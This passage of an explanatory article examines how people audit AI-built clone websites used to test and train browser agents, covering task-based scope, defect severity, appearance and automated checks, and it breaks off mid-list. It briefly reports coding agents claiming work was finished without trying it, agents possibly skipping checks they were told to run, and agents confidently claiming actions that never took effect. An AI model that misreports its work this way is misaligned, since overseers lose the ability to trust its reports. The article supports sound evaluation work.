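# Human auditing of AI-built evaluation environments: comparing clones with real software and the limits of automated checks

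## What an AI-built test environment is and why its builders copy real software

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It receives a picture or text description of the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls until it stops or reaches its step limit. To measure or train an agent, developers need an environment, which consists of software for the agent to operate, the software's data, a fixed starting state and a way to return to that state. During 2026, coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and repair program code, took over much of the work of writing environments. Many of these environments are clones, which imitate a particular website or application such as Airbnb or Gmail. Someone then has to check whether the clone behaves like the original, and in several projects people do this by hand.

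### The parts of an environment

*WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 cloned websites that coding agents and 57 human contributors built together. In one booking task on the Airbnb clone, the tested agent (the AI agent whose ability the test measures) must sign in to a given account and open a wishlist called "Winter cabins". It must compare the two cabins saved there by nightly rate, rating and hot tub, and look up the reviews of the second. Then it must book the first cabin for two guests on the dates shown and report the comparison, the total price and the confirmation code.

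| Part | What it is | In the cabin task |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The pages and controls that the agent sees and uses | Sign-in form, wishlist, cabin pages, booking form |
| Backend | The program behind the pages, which applies the application's rules | Checks the password, works out the total, creates the booking |
| Database | The place where the application stores its data | Accounts, cabins, wishlists, reviews, bookings |
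| Seed state | The fixed stored data from which every test run starts | The account exists and its wishlist holds two cabins |
| Reset | The operation that restores the seed state | Removes the new booking before the next run |
| Task | The instruction to the agent | The request to compare the cabins and book one |
| Verifier | The program that decides whether the agent did the task | Looks for the right new booking and checks the reported facts |

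An application's state is the data it has stored, which can differ from what the screen shows. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, includes this distinction in its definition of an environment as E = (S, A, T, O, D₀). S is the set of states the database can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take in the browser, and T is the rule by which the backend turns one state into the next. O maps the state to what the agent sees, and D₀ is the seed database. If a faulty clone displays "Booking confirmed" but stores nothing, a verifier that reads the database will fail the run, while one that reads only a screenshot may well pass it.

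In the same scheme, every task has a reference that the verifier checks the agent's work against. The reference is a stored answer for a question, or the change that should appear in the database for an action. The cabin task needs both, because the agent must report ratings and prices and also create a booking.

The parts of a test environment need not be separate programs. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) keeps the state of each cloned site in the browser's own storage, and visiting an address ending in "/clear" restores the default. Each *WebHarbor* site has a small database file, which a reset replaces with a frozen copy in about seven seconds on average. An auditor has to know where a clone stores its state to find the evidence of a finished booking.

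### Why tests move off live sites

The cabin task could be set on Airbnb itself, since some tests do use live sites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites.

Live sites change, though, and tasks written for them can go out of date. One WebVoyager task is to find business-class flights from Lisbon to Singapore on March 15, 2024, which can no longer be booked. *WebHarbor* found that website changes had made about 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. An earlier paper, *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that invalid tasks and outdated reference solutions made up 47% of the older material it analyzed. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that a change in a site's data can also make the stored answer wrong, so a correct run may count as a failure.

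Live sites also block automated visitors. In the *WebHarbor* experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, but the paper does not explain how the team counted them or what network it used. *Back to Basics* (2026) applied a strict rule to the same 300 tasks. It excluded only whole sites, not single failed attempts, and ignored CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) at login or sign-up. Nine sites met the rule, accounting for 20 tasks, or under 7%. Differences in counting rules and networks probably explain much of the gap, so the 38% figure is best read as one team's experience.

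Leaving out the unusable tasks also makes scores hard to compare. In *Back to Basics*, removing 107 outdated or unreachable WebVoyager tasks raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the developers of the agent Skyvern removed eight tasks and those of Convergence removed three, while the numbers for Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator are unknown. The four agents' published scores are between 82% and 87%, but a difference of a few points means little because the scores come from different sets of tasks.

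Actions on a live site also have real consequences. Booking a cabin spends money and takes the dates away from other guests. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let agents practise on live sites but drop a run when the agent's questions lead toward registering an account, paying at a real checkout or sending a real message. In a booking task, those are the steps of most interest. Live benchmarks mostly avoid tasks that require logging in for the same reason. By the count in *WebHarbor*, none of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks requires an account, and one of the 643 WebVoyager tasks explicitly tells the agent to sign in.

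Testers cannot reset a live website. If one agent books a cabin, the next agent finds those dates taken. Some changes of this kind are tolerable in an occasional test, but training repeats a task thousands of times and, as Pandya and colleagues argue, needs the same environment each time. Testers also cannot create rare conditions on a website they don't control. Garg and colleagues give the examples of an out-of-stock item, a slow network and recovery from an error.

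Testers on the live web also cannot read the site's database. They see only its pages, so live benchmarks rely on a second language model to judge screenshots and the agent's final answer. According to Pandya and colleagues, this judge typically errs by accepting the agent's confident claim about an action that never took effect. Phone apps raise the same difficulties. *ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives hidden internal state and irreversible payments and deletions as reasons to build simulated apps.

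### From hand-built sites to coding agents

The first widely used approach was to assemble websites by hand. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used open-source software to set up a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. They filled the sites with data from real ones, including about 90,000 products for the shop, and provided 812 tasks. Each site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. Restarting from the original package restores the seed state.

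Garg and colleagues built replicas of 11 well-known websites, including "Staynb", which is modelled on Airbnb, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one task, the agent must book a stay at the last place the user rented in London and message the landlord about it. Prices, availability and dates are fixed, and the replicas have no logins or CAPTCHAs.

People had to configure or write each of these sites, and the collections stayed small. In 2026 coding agents took over most of the writing. Some of the new pipelines, such as the early *InfiniteWeb* (2026), generate working websites without copying a named original. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) starts from a finite-state machine, a formal list of the states a site can be in and the moves between them, which coding agents turn into a website.

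Other pipelines make clones. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 writes a working copy of a real site from screenshots, along with scripts to start and reset it. Awadallah and colleagues recorded people using the original applications. A coding agent wrote the clones from those recordings, and people reviewed them over several rounds. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) produced 244 sites from web addresses, with no manual work on individual sites after the initial setup and authorisation. The 153 sites of *WebHarbor* took about five months to build, with human reviewers involved throughout.

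Builders copy real software because they usually want to know how an agent will perform on the software people use. A developer who tests an agent on bookings, for example, usually cares about bookings on real sites. An invented website would be easier to defend because it has no original to differ from, but *CUA-Universe* (2026) argues that generated websites leave a gap between the simulation and actual software. Zhou and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2023 about the simplified environments of that time. Both arguments support aiming for realism, but neither establishes that a given clone is realistic.

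### Clones and real software in a sandbox

Developers can sometimes get a private, resettable version of an application without building a copy, by installing the real program in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system where the agent's actions affect nothing outside. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used coding agents to set up 200 applications this way. One script installs the program, a second loads data and settings, and a third prepares the starting point of a particular task.

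An environment made this way around the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc contains Calc itself. If a formula gives an odd result, that is how the installed version of Calc behaves, so an auditor has no imitation to compare with an original. The environment's set-up and data still need checking, because Aggarwal and colleagues found that their coding agents left software on the wrong starting screen, used placeholder data or reported work as finished without trying it out.

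That would make sandboxed software the better choice, but it is often unavailable. Aggarwal and colleagues could keep only about 3,400 applications from a catalogue of about 16,600. A program had to run without an online account, be free, have a graphical interface and need no hardware beyond what a computer can simulate. Airbnb fails the first condition because its booking service needs the company's own servers. For such products, a developer must either write a clone or settle for a different program of the same type.

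The second option produces environments that are easy to misread. In *WebArena*, the code-hosting site is GitLab itself, but the site called Reddit runs on Postmill, a separate open-source forum program. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes both real programs and look-alikes among its 20 applications. It lists Slack as the "reference application" for Mattermost, a real messaging program, and X as the reference for a look-alike named X-Lite. The paper states that the reference indicates a pattern of work and does not imply the same data or features. An agent's score in Mattermost therefore measures its performance in real software, but not in Slack. Anyone who wants to use that score as evidence about Slack has to compare the two programs, as they would with a clone.

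### Working and matching

Whether a clone works and whether it resembles real software are separate questions that are easily confused. A clone works if its pages load, the booking form stores a booking, the reset removes it, and someone can complete the cabin task from start to finish. Anyone with the clone's code, its database and a browser can check this, even if they have never seen Airbnb. *AutoWebWorld*'s pipeline replays sequences of actions on the generated site and keeps those that reach the intended state, so the standard of success lies entirely within the environment. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) requires more than a plausible interface, since tasks must also run under consistent backend behaviour. This is a stricter test of whether the site works, but a site could pass it and still resemble no product in use.

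The second question is whether the clone matches the original. Answering it requires a reference outside the clone. Suppose the original made every user choose the number of guests, but the clone automatically set it to two. The cabin task would still run without a fault, the database would hold the right booking, and the verifier would pass it. An auditor who tested only the clone could find nothing wrong, because nothing in its code shows that a step is missing. They would see the difference within minutes of using the original or watching a recording of someone using it.

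Xie and colleagues note that a browser gives access to a site's pages and responses but not to its private backend, so a comparison between a clone and the real site can cover only observed behaviour. In their pipeline, the comparison is made by a second AI system rather than a person. This system is separate from the builder and checks each clone against material captured from the source site. Among 229 pairs of reports from the two systems, the builder's own checks passed in 219, and the separate check found supported discrepancies in 39. These records are a rough guide at best. Some of the discrepancies were plain faults, such as broken images, that a better internal check could have caught, and both systems are certain to have examined the same version of the clone in only one of the 39 pairs.

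## Deciding which differences from the real software matter

A clone always differs from its original in more ways than anyone could fix. *WebHarbor* gives Amazon's product catalogue and YouTube's video library as examples of what no team could practically rebuild, and every commercial site has settings, help pages and special cases that its copy lacks. Before comparing the two, an auditor therefore has to decide what must match. The usual method is to start with the tasks agents will perform in the clone and require a match wherever those tasks depend on the software's behaviour or content.

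### Letting the tasks set the scope

For each task, *WebHarbor* specifies the pages where the agent starts and finishes, the items and details the agent must be able to see, the actions it must take in the browser, and the changes that must remain in the database. These requirements determine which pages, addresses, images and data the clone has to provide, which the paper calls the "task-relevant support surface".

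For the cabin task, the surface includes the sign-in form, the wishlist, both cabin pages, the reviews, the booking form, the price calculation and the confirmation. Airbnb also sells gift cards and has tools for hosts, but the task uses neither, so their absence is not a defect. If the developers later add a task about cancelling a stay, the clone will need another audit that covers the cancellation rules and the refund.

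Pandya and colleagues define the "depth" of an environment in similar terms. A flow is the sequence of screens, controls and responses by which a user gets something done. An environment is deep if it supports every flow its tasks require, from start to finish through the interface, and if each flow leaves an effect in the stored data that is precise enough to check. Depth therefore doesn't depend on the number of features. A lodging clone can be deep without gift cards if no task needs them, but it is shallow if a task requires setting the number of guests and the booking form doesn't allow it.

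The definition breaks down into five properties, shown here with examples from a lodging clone.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fidelity | Controls, permissions and errors follow the product's logic | The form refuses dates that another guest has booked |
| Coherent state | A change appears on every screen and for every user it concerns | A new booking appears in the guest's trips and the host's calendar |
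| Workflow depth | An early choice constrains what happens later | The dates determine which cabins are free and what they cost |
| Authoritative verification | The stored data show whether the task succeeded | The database holds the cabin, dates and guest count |
| Domain value | The flow is worth improving | People want agents that can book a stay |

An auditor can compare the first three directly with the original. Authoritative verification concerns the verifier, and domain value is a reason to choose one flow over another.

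"The product's logic" only makes sense when an environment copies a particular product, and some environments don't. EchoStay, Pandya and colleagues' lodging environment, holds about 3,700 listings from a public dataset of short-term rentals, but it imitates lodging marketplaces in general. If marketplaces differ on whether users enter the number of guests before or after seeing a total, EchoStay could follow either order. An auditor must name the site and version that the clone should match before calling a difference a defect.

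The weakness of scoping by task is that the list of requirements tends to follow the intended route through the site, which agents often leave. They open the wrong cabin, change the dates, press the back button or try a filter. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that an agent trained among fake buttons learns only a "happy path", a single route on which everything goes well. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the coding agent builds a general version of the app before it receives the tasks, partly to avoid fitting the app too closely to one route. The *WebHarbor* team kept its task-based scope but told its coding agents that every visible filter, tab, sorting control and form must have a meaningful effect.

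A sensible scope therefore includes what the tasks need and what a competent agent might plausibly try along the way. Deciding what counts as plausible takes judgement, and it is best to write the boundary down before the audit begins, because afterwards it is tempting to leave out whatever the clone does badly.

### Four questions to ask about a difference

Once the scope is fixed, an auditor can ask the same four questions about each difference:

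- Does it change which actions succeed?
- Does it change what the application stores?
- Does it change how hard the task is?
- Does it change the verdict, that is, whether the verifier passes the run?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the difference can stay. For any other difference, the auditor should also record whether it makes the clone easier or harder than the original, because easier clones raise an agent's score and harder ones lower it, and the two errors can cancel out in an average.

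Missing steps usually make a clone easier. For example, a guest count preset to two lets an agent pass the cabin task without using that control. If the task asked for three guests, the agent would have to open the control anyway, and the preset would hardly matter. So the severity of a defect depends on the task as well as the clone.

Missing error messages can make a task harder or easier. Suppose an agent enters the wrong weekend, which another guest has already booked. The original would reject the booking, and the agent might notice its mistake and correct it. A clone that accepts any dates would store the wrong booking and the run would fail, so this task is harder in the clone. If the task is to find and book a free weekend, the same omission makes it much easier, because every weekend appears to be free. Missing permission checks have similar effects. Pandya and colleagues attribute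 much of the difficulty of important systems to permissions, shared state and audit histories, which they say shallow clones leave out.

Some faults appear only when an auditor follows a change from one screen to another. As *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* puts it, "locally plausible pages may still contain globally invalid workflows". For example, a clone might store a booking correctly but fail to list it on the guest's "Trips" page. An agent that checks the page, finds nothing and books again has acted reasonably, but whether it passes depends on the verifier. The grading rules in Pandya and colleagues allow extra changes, so the duplicate booking would probably pass. *WebHarbor*'s verifiers check the exact change in the database, so they would probably reject it. Such faults can also involve two users, as when a guest's message never reaches the host's inbox.

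Having too little data in a clone mainly makes tasks easier. Another *WebHarbor* task asks the agent to compare the two cheapest cultural tours in New York and book the cheaper one for three guests. If the clone holds only two such tours, the agent has no need to sort or filter. A clone can avoid this without copying Airbnb's whole inventory. *WebHarbor* instructs its coding agents to give each site roughly 50 to 200 main items and at least six plausible results for a natural search, including some that narrowly fail the task's conditions.

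The type of control matters too. Liu and colleagues gave five agents 11 tasks that needed fine control, such as dragging a slider, setting a date picker or holding down a button to open a menu. People completed all 11. The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, completed five, and the others averaged between about 0.5 and 1.5. These results are a poor guide to what newer, stronger agents can do, but they show how much easier a clone can make a task by replacing the original's calendar with a plain text box.

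EchoStay had the opposite problem, a guest-count control that broke booking tasks without any visible error. Pandya and colleagues note that a person may set such a control easily, while an agent that cannot operate it leaves the default unchanged and stores the wrong booking. After the repair, the share of affected bookings that could be completed rose from 48% to 78%. An auditor should check the real site before ordering a repair like this. If the real control is just as awkward for agents, the difficulty is real, and removing it from the clone would make the test easier than the real task.

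Timing is the hardest of these to judge, because a live site has no single correct speed. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, adds network delays, pop-ups and cookie notices, on the grounds that real sites have them and "sterile" environments such as WebArena do not. A delay can change what an agent does. For example, the agent may press a booking button again if nothing seems to happen for five seconds. A clone can also be too slow. After Pandya and colleagues repaired a forum environment's interface and sped up its page loading, agents solved 36 of 37 previously failed tasks, though the paper does not separate the effects of the two repairs. Ordinary variation in loading time is a minor difference for most booking tasks, but it becomes serious when the original has a time limit, such as a price that expires.

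Builders introduce some differences on purpose. Pandya and colleagues fix the date and freeze the data so that a task means the same thing on every run, and they accept some loss of surface realism. *WebHarbor* replaces some interactive maps and live price tickers with static versions. *StressWeb* (2026) adds structured disturbances to controllable web environments, which lets testers measure an agent's response to each kind. An auditor should put deliberate omissions through the same four questions and list them in the audit record. A static map is harmless in the cabin task but would ruin a task to find the cabin nearest a lake.

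### Ranking the defects in a lodging clone

For an auditor examining an Airbnb clone for the cabin task and the tour task, four levels of severity are usually enough. A blocker makes the verdict wrong, because correct work fails or a run passes without achieving the result. A major defect leaves the verdict usable but substantially changes the work. A minor defect has a small or uncertain effect on difficulty. The auditor records anything else as a note, which needs no repair.

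| Difference from the original | What it changes | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The guest control ignores the agent's clicks, so every booking is for one guest | Correct work fails in both tasks | Blocker |
| The tour page confirms a booking for a date that is full, and the verifier accepts it | A run passes that the original would have refused | Blocker |
| The cabin form starts with two guests; the original requires a choice | The agent can skip a step in the cabin task | Major |
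| New bookings do not appear under "Trips" | An agent that checks its work may book twice | Major |
| New York has only two cultural tours | The agent has no need to search or compare | Major |
| Dates go into a text box; the original has a calendar | The task is easier, by an amount that depends on the agent | Major until tested |
| The clone accepts cabin dates that another guest holds | An agent that enters the wrong dates gets no warning | Minor here, major if the task is to find free dates |
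| Pages load at once; the original takes a few seconds | The agent never has to wait or retry | Minor |
| A cabin's photograph shows a beach hut | The picture contradicts the text, though neither task depends on it | Minor here, a blocker if the task is to choose by photograph |
| The logo and button colours are slightly off | Probably nothing | Note |
| The host's tax page is missing | Nothing, since no task reaches it | Note |

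The repair order should also depend on how many tasks each defect affects. Pandya and colleagues group failures by common cause and repair the causes that affect the most tasks first, so a faulty guest control comes before a fault in one cabin's description. Their pipeline records "hard blockers" separately from "advisory risks" and does not advance an environment that has an open blocker.

The ranking applies only to these two tasks. If the developers added a task for hosts, the missing tax page might become a blocker. An audit report is more useful when it gives the reason beside each rating, because the next auditor can then revise the list without repeating all the work.

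### The shallow-versus-deep experiment

Pandya and colleagues tested whether an environment's depth affects what an agent learns. They chose two live sites from the WebVoyager benchmark, Allrecipes (a recipe site) and Hugging Face (where developers share AI models and datasets), and built shallow and deep environments for the same two domains. Tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while tasks in the deep ones had steps that depended on each other, so an early action changed the later state, options and checks.

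The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model that had received just enough training to use the browser controls. They trained one version of it on runs from the shallow environments and another on runs from the deep ones. The base model and both trained versions then attempted public WebVoyager tasks on the live sites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Live site | Base model | After shallow training | After deep training |
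|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Hugging Face | 48.0 | 48.0 | 65.0 |

Shallow training lowered the score on Allrecipes and left it unchanged on Hugging Face, while deep training raised both. In the run records, the deeply trained model repeated itself less, and the number of Hugging Face tasks that ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9 out of 37, which may explain the difference. Pandya and colleagues think an easy environment never penalizes habits such as pressing a button again after it did nothing, so the model keeps them.

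The result is suggestive, but the experiment covered only two sites with a few dozen tasks each. The five-point drop on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is about six tasks and is harder to attribute to chance. The two sets of training runs were of comparable size, but the researchers did not match them run for run. They interpret the result as evidence that shallow training can be worse than none, and do not use it to estimate how much depth helps.

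The tasks also differed between environments, which makes the result harder for an auditor to interpret. Long tasks with dependent steps might have produced much of the gain even in a less faithful clone. Separating the two effects would require short tasks in a deep environment, which the experiment did not include. Such tasks might have taught little even if the clone were perfect. The experiment also did not compare clones that matched their originals closely with clones that matched them poorly.

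The experiment also measured an effect on training. When a clone is used only for testing, the agent learns nothing from it, and the risk is a misleading score. A shallow test might inflate every agent's score equally or might favour an agent that is good at short tasks, and these results cannot show which. The case for depth in evaluation rests on the simpler argument that a test cannot measure how an agent handles a step the clone lacks.

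In a related experiment, Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, again favouring depth, and trained a model on runs from them. Its combined success rate on the four live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a similar model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. This is good evidence that practice in replicas can help on the originals. However, this experiment also had no shallow replicas for comparison, so it does not show whether depth contributed to the gain.

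### Whether appearance matters

Builders disagree most openly about appearance. Pandya and colleagues write that "what matters is not the pixels" but whether an action's consequences reach other screens and users. A clone that looks convincing can still lose a message between sender and recipient, and an inspector who judges by eye may approve it. Pandya and colleagues' verifiers read the database, so a wrong shade of blue cannot directly affect the verdict.

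*WebHarbor*'s reviewers compare each clone with the target site for appearance as well as function, because the agent sees the rendered page. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects or faulty image files, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions. The finished sites average about 1,320 image files each. By the WebHarbor team's count, CUA-Gym, another collection of generated sites, averages fewer than one. CUA-Gym's Amazon clone has roughly the right storefront layout but shows generic scenery where the products should be.

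How much a difference matters depends partly on what the tested agent receives. The models that Awadallah and colleagues trained receive up to three recent screenshots and a shortened page address, but none of the page's code. Liu and colleagues also gave their agents only screenshots. Other agents read an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's controls and labels. Such an agent may not detect a wrong photograph, but it could have trouble finding a button that has no label, even if the button looks perfect. Amazon accordingly includes the page's code structure, layout and script behaviour in its idea of realism. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on 2,910 tasks covering 97 types of interface component, using four ways of presenting the page to the agent, and found that both the representation and the visual context strongly affected performance.

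*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of appearance. It describes six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, whose look and content a tester can change without changing the underlying program. Seven agents attempted 15 easy tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, under eight variations, in more than 10,000 runs. UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, did worse with a dark theme and got stuck in loops nearly twice as often. The other agents did not show this pattern, although changes in appearance affected some of them in other ways.

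In the study, the average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 63% to 4% across versions of the apps, but those versions included German text and deliberately misleading descriptions as well as new colours and fonts. The model lost most with the German text and misleading descriptions, so the range is not a measure of sensitivity to appearance. The agents also date from 2025, and current ones may vary less. The study still shows that a change that leaves a program's logic intact can alter an agent's score, and that the effect varies from agent to agent.

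Auditors also have reason not to demand an exact visual copy. Real applications come in light and dark themes and in many languages and window sizes, and companies redesign them, so a clone that perfectly reproduces one screenshot matches only one of many legitimate appearances. Ullrich and colleagues found that testing an agent in a single fixed version understates how much its success fluctuates.

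The two sides differ less in practice than their statements suggest. Pandya and colleagues also built an environment for date pickers, with 100 training pages in six visual styles, because a model could find the right listing and then stall at an unfamiliar calendar. Their base model completed 60.0% of tasks on common kinds of date picker but only 34.0% on unusual ones, such as scroll wheels and heat-map calendars. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 89.8% on the common kinds and 94.7% on the unusual ones. The two sets of tasks differed in more than the control, so the comparison is rough, but the form of the control clearly mattered far more to the weaker model. A date picker's form is partly appearance and partly behaviour, so an auditor who sets "the pixels" aside could easily miss a difference in form.

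Appearance matters most when a picture or the layout contains information the task requires. An agent asked to choose the cabin with a view of the lake needs photographs of the right cabins. Layout also matters when it determines whether the agent can find a control. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that had to find an event in a simulated Gmail, where the calendar was behind a side menu. The agent searched the email, found nothing and kept scrolling. A clone with a calendar button on the first screen would have removed the difficulty, even with the same database and rules.

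Exact colours, spacing, fonts and logos matter much less, provided the text stays legible and each control keeps its type, place and visibility. The replicas that Awadallah and colleagues built differed noticeably from the live sites in layout, advertisements and loading time, and training in them still helped. This is some evidence that a training environment need not be visually exact. It is weaker evidence that a test can have careless visuals, because a small difference in difficulty can change which of two agents scores higher. *WebHarbor* also reports that training in its clones improved an agent on live sites, but it compared this with training on the live web, so the contribution of the images is unknown.

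When an auditor cannot decide whether a visual difference matters, the developer can settle it with a small experiment. The developer makes a second version of the clone with only that feature changed, resets both versions to the same seed state, and runs the tested agent on the same tasks several times in each. If the success rates clearly differ, the developer should add the feature to the repair list. If they are similar, the developer can simply note the difference for that agent, but should repeat the comparison before testing an agent that reads the page differently.

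## Running the automated checks

Builders run automated checks before a person compares the clone with the real application, because the checks take little effort and catch obvious faults, such as a dead sign-in form, that would waste a reviewer's time. An auditor who receives a list of passes needs to know what each check executed and what it compared the clone with. Without that information, the auditor could easily mistake the list for evidence that the clone is realistic.

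### WebHarbor's five stages

*WebHarbor* is a good worked example because it includes the instructions that its coding agents follow. These instructions divide building a site into five stages, each with conditions that the agent must meet.

| Stage | What the coding agent does | Condition for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clone the site | Studies the live site in a browser and writes the copy | The copy loads, has content, responds to input and resets |
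| 2. Design tasks | Writes 15 to 20 tasks and walks through each one in the clone | Each task has its pages, controls and answer, or goes on a list of gaps for stage 3 |
| 3. Extend the site | Carries out every task and adds whatever is missing | Every task works, with no broken forms or placeholder pages |
| 4. Harden the tasks | Removes answers that appear too early, adds near-miss items and corrects inconsistent data | No answer leaks, and each task has at least five near misses |
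| 5. Fix the seed state | Settles the starting data and images, then tests restart and reset | Changes survive a restart, and a reset restores the exact seed |

Only the first stage sends the agent to the live site. The agent records the pages, navigation and forms, and saves screenshots along with the time, language region, window size and addresses of the visit. Later stages require it to preserve the site's conventions, but not to revisit the site. If the agent missed the guest-count step in stage 1, a clone with the count preset to two could still complete all five stages.

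An agent may skip a check it was told to run, so it has to hand over records, including a pass or fail for every task, screenshots and the result of the database comparison. An auditor should ask for these records rather than accept a statement that the stage is complete.

### Starting the clone

A smoke test starts the application and confirms that its main pages and controls respond. In the *WebHarbor* pipeline, the coding agent starts the clone in an isolated container and checks that every core page and the important images load. It also views the pages in wide and narrow windows and checks that each image matches the item beside it.

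Some teams also inspect the code. In *SOFTWAREGYM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 182 new desktop programs, such as picture and table editors. One agent writes the program and a manual that lists each function and how to check it. A second agent compares the code with the manual and repairs any function that lacks a working button, the logic behind it or a way to save the result.

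Passing these checks shows that the program runs and that its code contains the listed functions. A lodging clone could pass them and load its cabin pages with their photographs, but its booking form could still store the wrong dates.

### Why the tests need a real browser

The next checks operate the site's controls. They need to do this through the page, because the controls are bypassed by a plain HTTP request, which a program sends straight to the site's server without opening a page. A test script could book a cabin by sending the server a cabin number, two dates and a guest count, and the test would pass even if the page's "Reserve" button did nothing.

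The *WebHarbor* team forbids its coding agents to substitute such requests for a rendered browser. The agents must use Playwright, a tool that lets a program open pages, click and type in a real browser. The instructions name five things that plain requests do not expose:

- **Client-side validation:** the page's own checks on a form, such as refusing a check-out date that falls before check-in.
- **Route guards:** code that sends a signed-out visitor to the sign-in form.
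- **Asynchronous redirects:** moves to another page once a reply arrives, for example from payment to confirmation.
- **Hidden fields:** values that a form sends without showing them, such as the cabin's identifier.
- **The rendered page:** the structure that the agent finally sees, which scripts may assemble after the server's first reply.

Plain requests can also raise false alarms. If a page loads its list of cabins with a script, the server's first reply may contain no cabins, and a test that reads only that reply will report them missing. Requests are still a quick way to find out whether the server is up.

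A browser script imitates an agent more closely than an HTTP request does, but it can succeed with a control that some agents can't use. Playwright usually finds a control through the page's code and can fill in a field directly, while an agent that works from screenshots has to recognise the control and click in the right place.

### Checking every control against a plan

To test a control, a checking agent needs a description of what the control should do. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that description before they build the site. Their pipeline uses three agents and has produced 94 imitation web applications.

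A planning agent reads about the real product and collects screenshots of it. It then writes a design document, a description of the layouts and main workflows, a data model and a prioritized list of features. A development agent writes the site from these files. A testing agent opens the site in a browser, operates every control on the list and compares the result with the plan. It also compares the site with any reference screenshots it has.

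The testing agent grades faults as P0, P1 or P2, with P0 the most urgent, and the development agent repairs them. They repeat this until no P0 or P1 fault remains. If a site still has one after the last allowed round, Wang and colleagues mark the site for manual review and leave it out of the released collection until someone resolves the problem.

A pass means that the site does what the plan specifies, apart from any remaining P2 faults. It does little to catch gaps in the plan itself. The planning agent leaves out sign-in by design, so the Booking.com clone has no login page, and the testing agent has no reason to report one missing. The same omission in an Airbnb clone would remove the first step of the cabin task. The planning agent does run again if a basic gap is found, for example when a screenshot of the real site shows a feature missing from the list.

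### Golden-path tests

Controls that work one at a time may still fail when used in sequence. A golden-path test is a script that runs through one intended sequence of actions for a task and checks the result. For the cabin task, the script would sign in, open the "Winter cabins" wishlist, book the first cabin for two guests and check the database for the new booking.

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate small web application for each training task. An agent first attempts the task in a real WeChat mini-app, a small program that runs inside the Chinese messaging service. The researchers keep the screenshots and actions even if the attempt fails. A code-writing model then uses this recording to write an imitation of the app, including a verifier.

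The model rereads its own code, especially the verifier, and writes a Playwright script for the ideal route. The environment passes if the script can operate the controls and the change in stored data triggers the verifier. If it fails, the pipeline retries up to five times. Only environments that pass enter the training pool.

A pass shows that one route works from start to finish, but not that wrong routes fail. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the task is to order a beef burger without onions. The verifier can give half the credit for a burger in the cart and half for the absence of onions. An empty cart would then earn half the credit, and a script that only orders the right burger would not expose the error. Wang and colleagues guard against such errors by also running the verifier on the untouched starting state, which must score zero.

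The same model writes the imitation app and its golden-path script, so a single misunderstanding can affect both. If the model overlooked the guest-count step, the imitation would lack it and the script would skip it. The test would still pass, because the script does not compare the imitation with the recording of the real app.

The third *WebHarbor* stage runs a similar test for every task on a site. The coding agent starts from the seed state, works through the task in the browser and adds whatever is missing, such as a page, a form or a stored record. It then rebuilds the site and repeats the whole task. It also goes beyond the ideal route by trying empty and malformed forms, incomplete search terms and the back button, but it often has to judge for itself how the site should respond.

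### Restart and reset

A change made on a site, such as a cabin booking, should survive a restart and disappear after a reset. To test the restart, the *WebHarbor* agent makes a change through the site's pages, restarts the site and checks whether the change is still there. If it is gone, the site probably stored it only in memory.

For the reset test, the agent restores the seed state and compares the live database file with the frozen copy byte by byte. This is stricter than searching for leftover bookings, because the agent doesn't have to guess which tables a task may have changed. The comparison also catches differences that are probably harmless. The sites use SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file, and a start-up routine that saves without changing any data can still alter the file's internal records. The instructions therefore require each routine that fills the database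 to stop immediately if its data already exist.

A pass shows that every run starts with the same stored data, but the data may still be wrong, since a reset restores a wrong price as exactly as a correct one. The check also covers only the database file. The replicas that Garg and colleagues built keep their state in the browser, so comparing server files would reveal nothing about that state. The *WebHarbor* team handles two things outside the database separately, by giving each task a fresh browser session and fixing the date for tasks with phrases such as "next weekend".

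Tests that run many agents at once must also keep each agent from seeing another's changes. Pandya and colleagues give each run its own copy of the database, while Wang and colleagues give each run a session identifier that confines every change and reset to that run. An auditor can check that runs are isolated by booking a cabin in one session and looking for the booking in another.

### Claims about pages and stored data

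Pandya and colleagues also check the application as a whole, before they generate its final set of tasks. People write short descriptions of scenarios, tasks and features, and AI agents expand these into a specification. The agents then turn the specification into a list of claims about the site's addresses, stored data and behaviour that a machine can check. They do all this before generating any of the application. For a lodging site, the claims might include:

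- A signed-in guest can open the booking page of any available listing.
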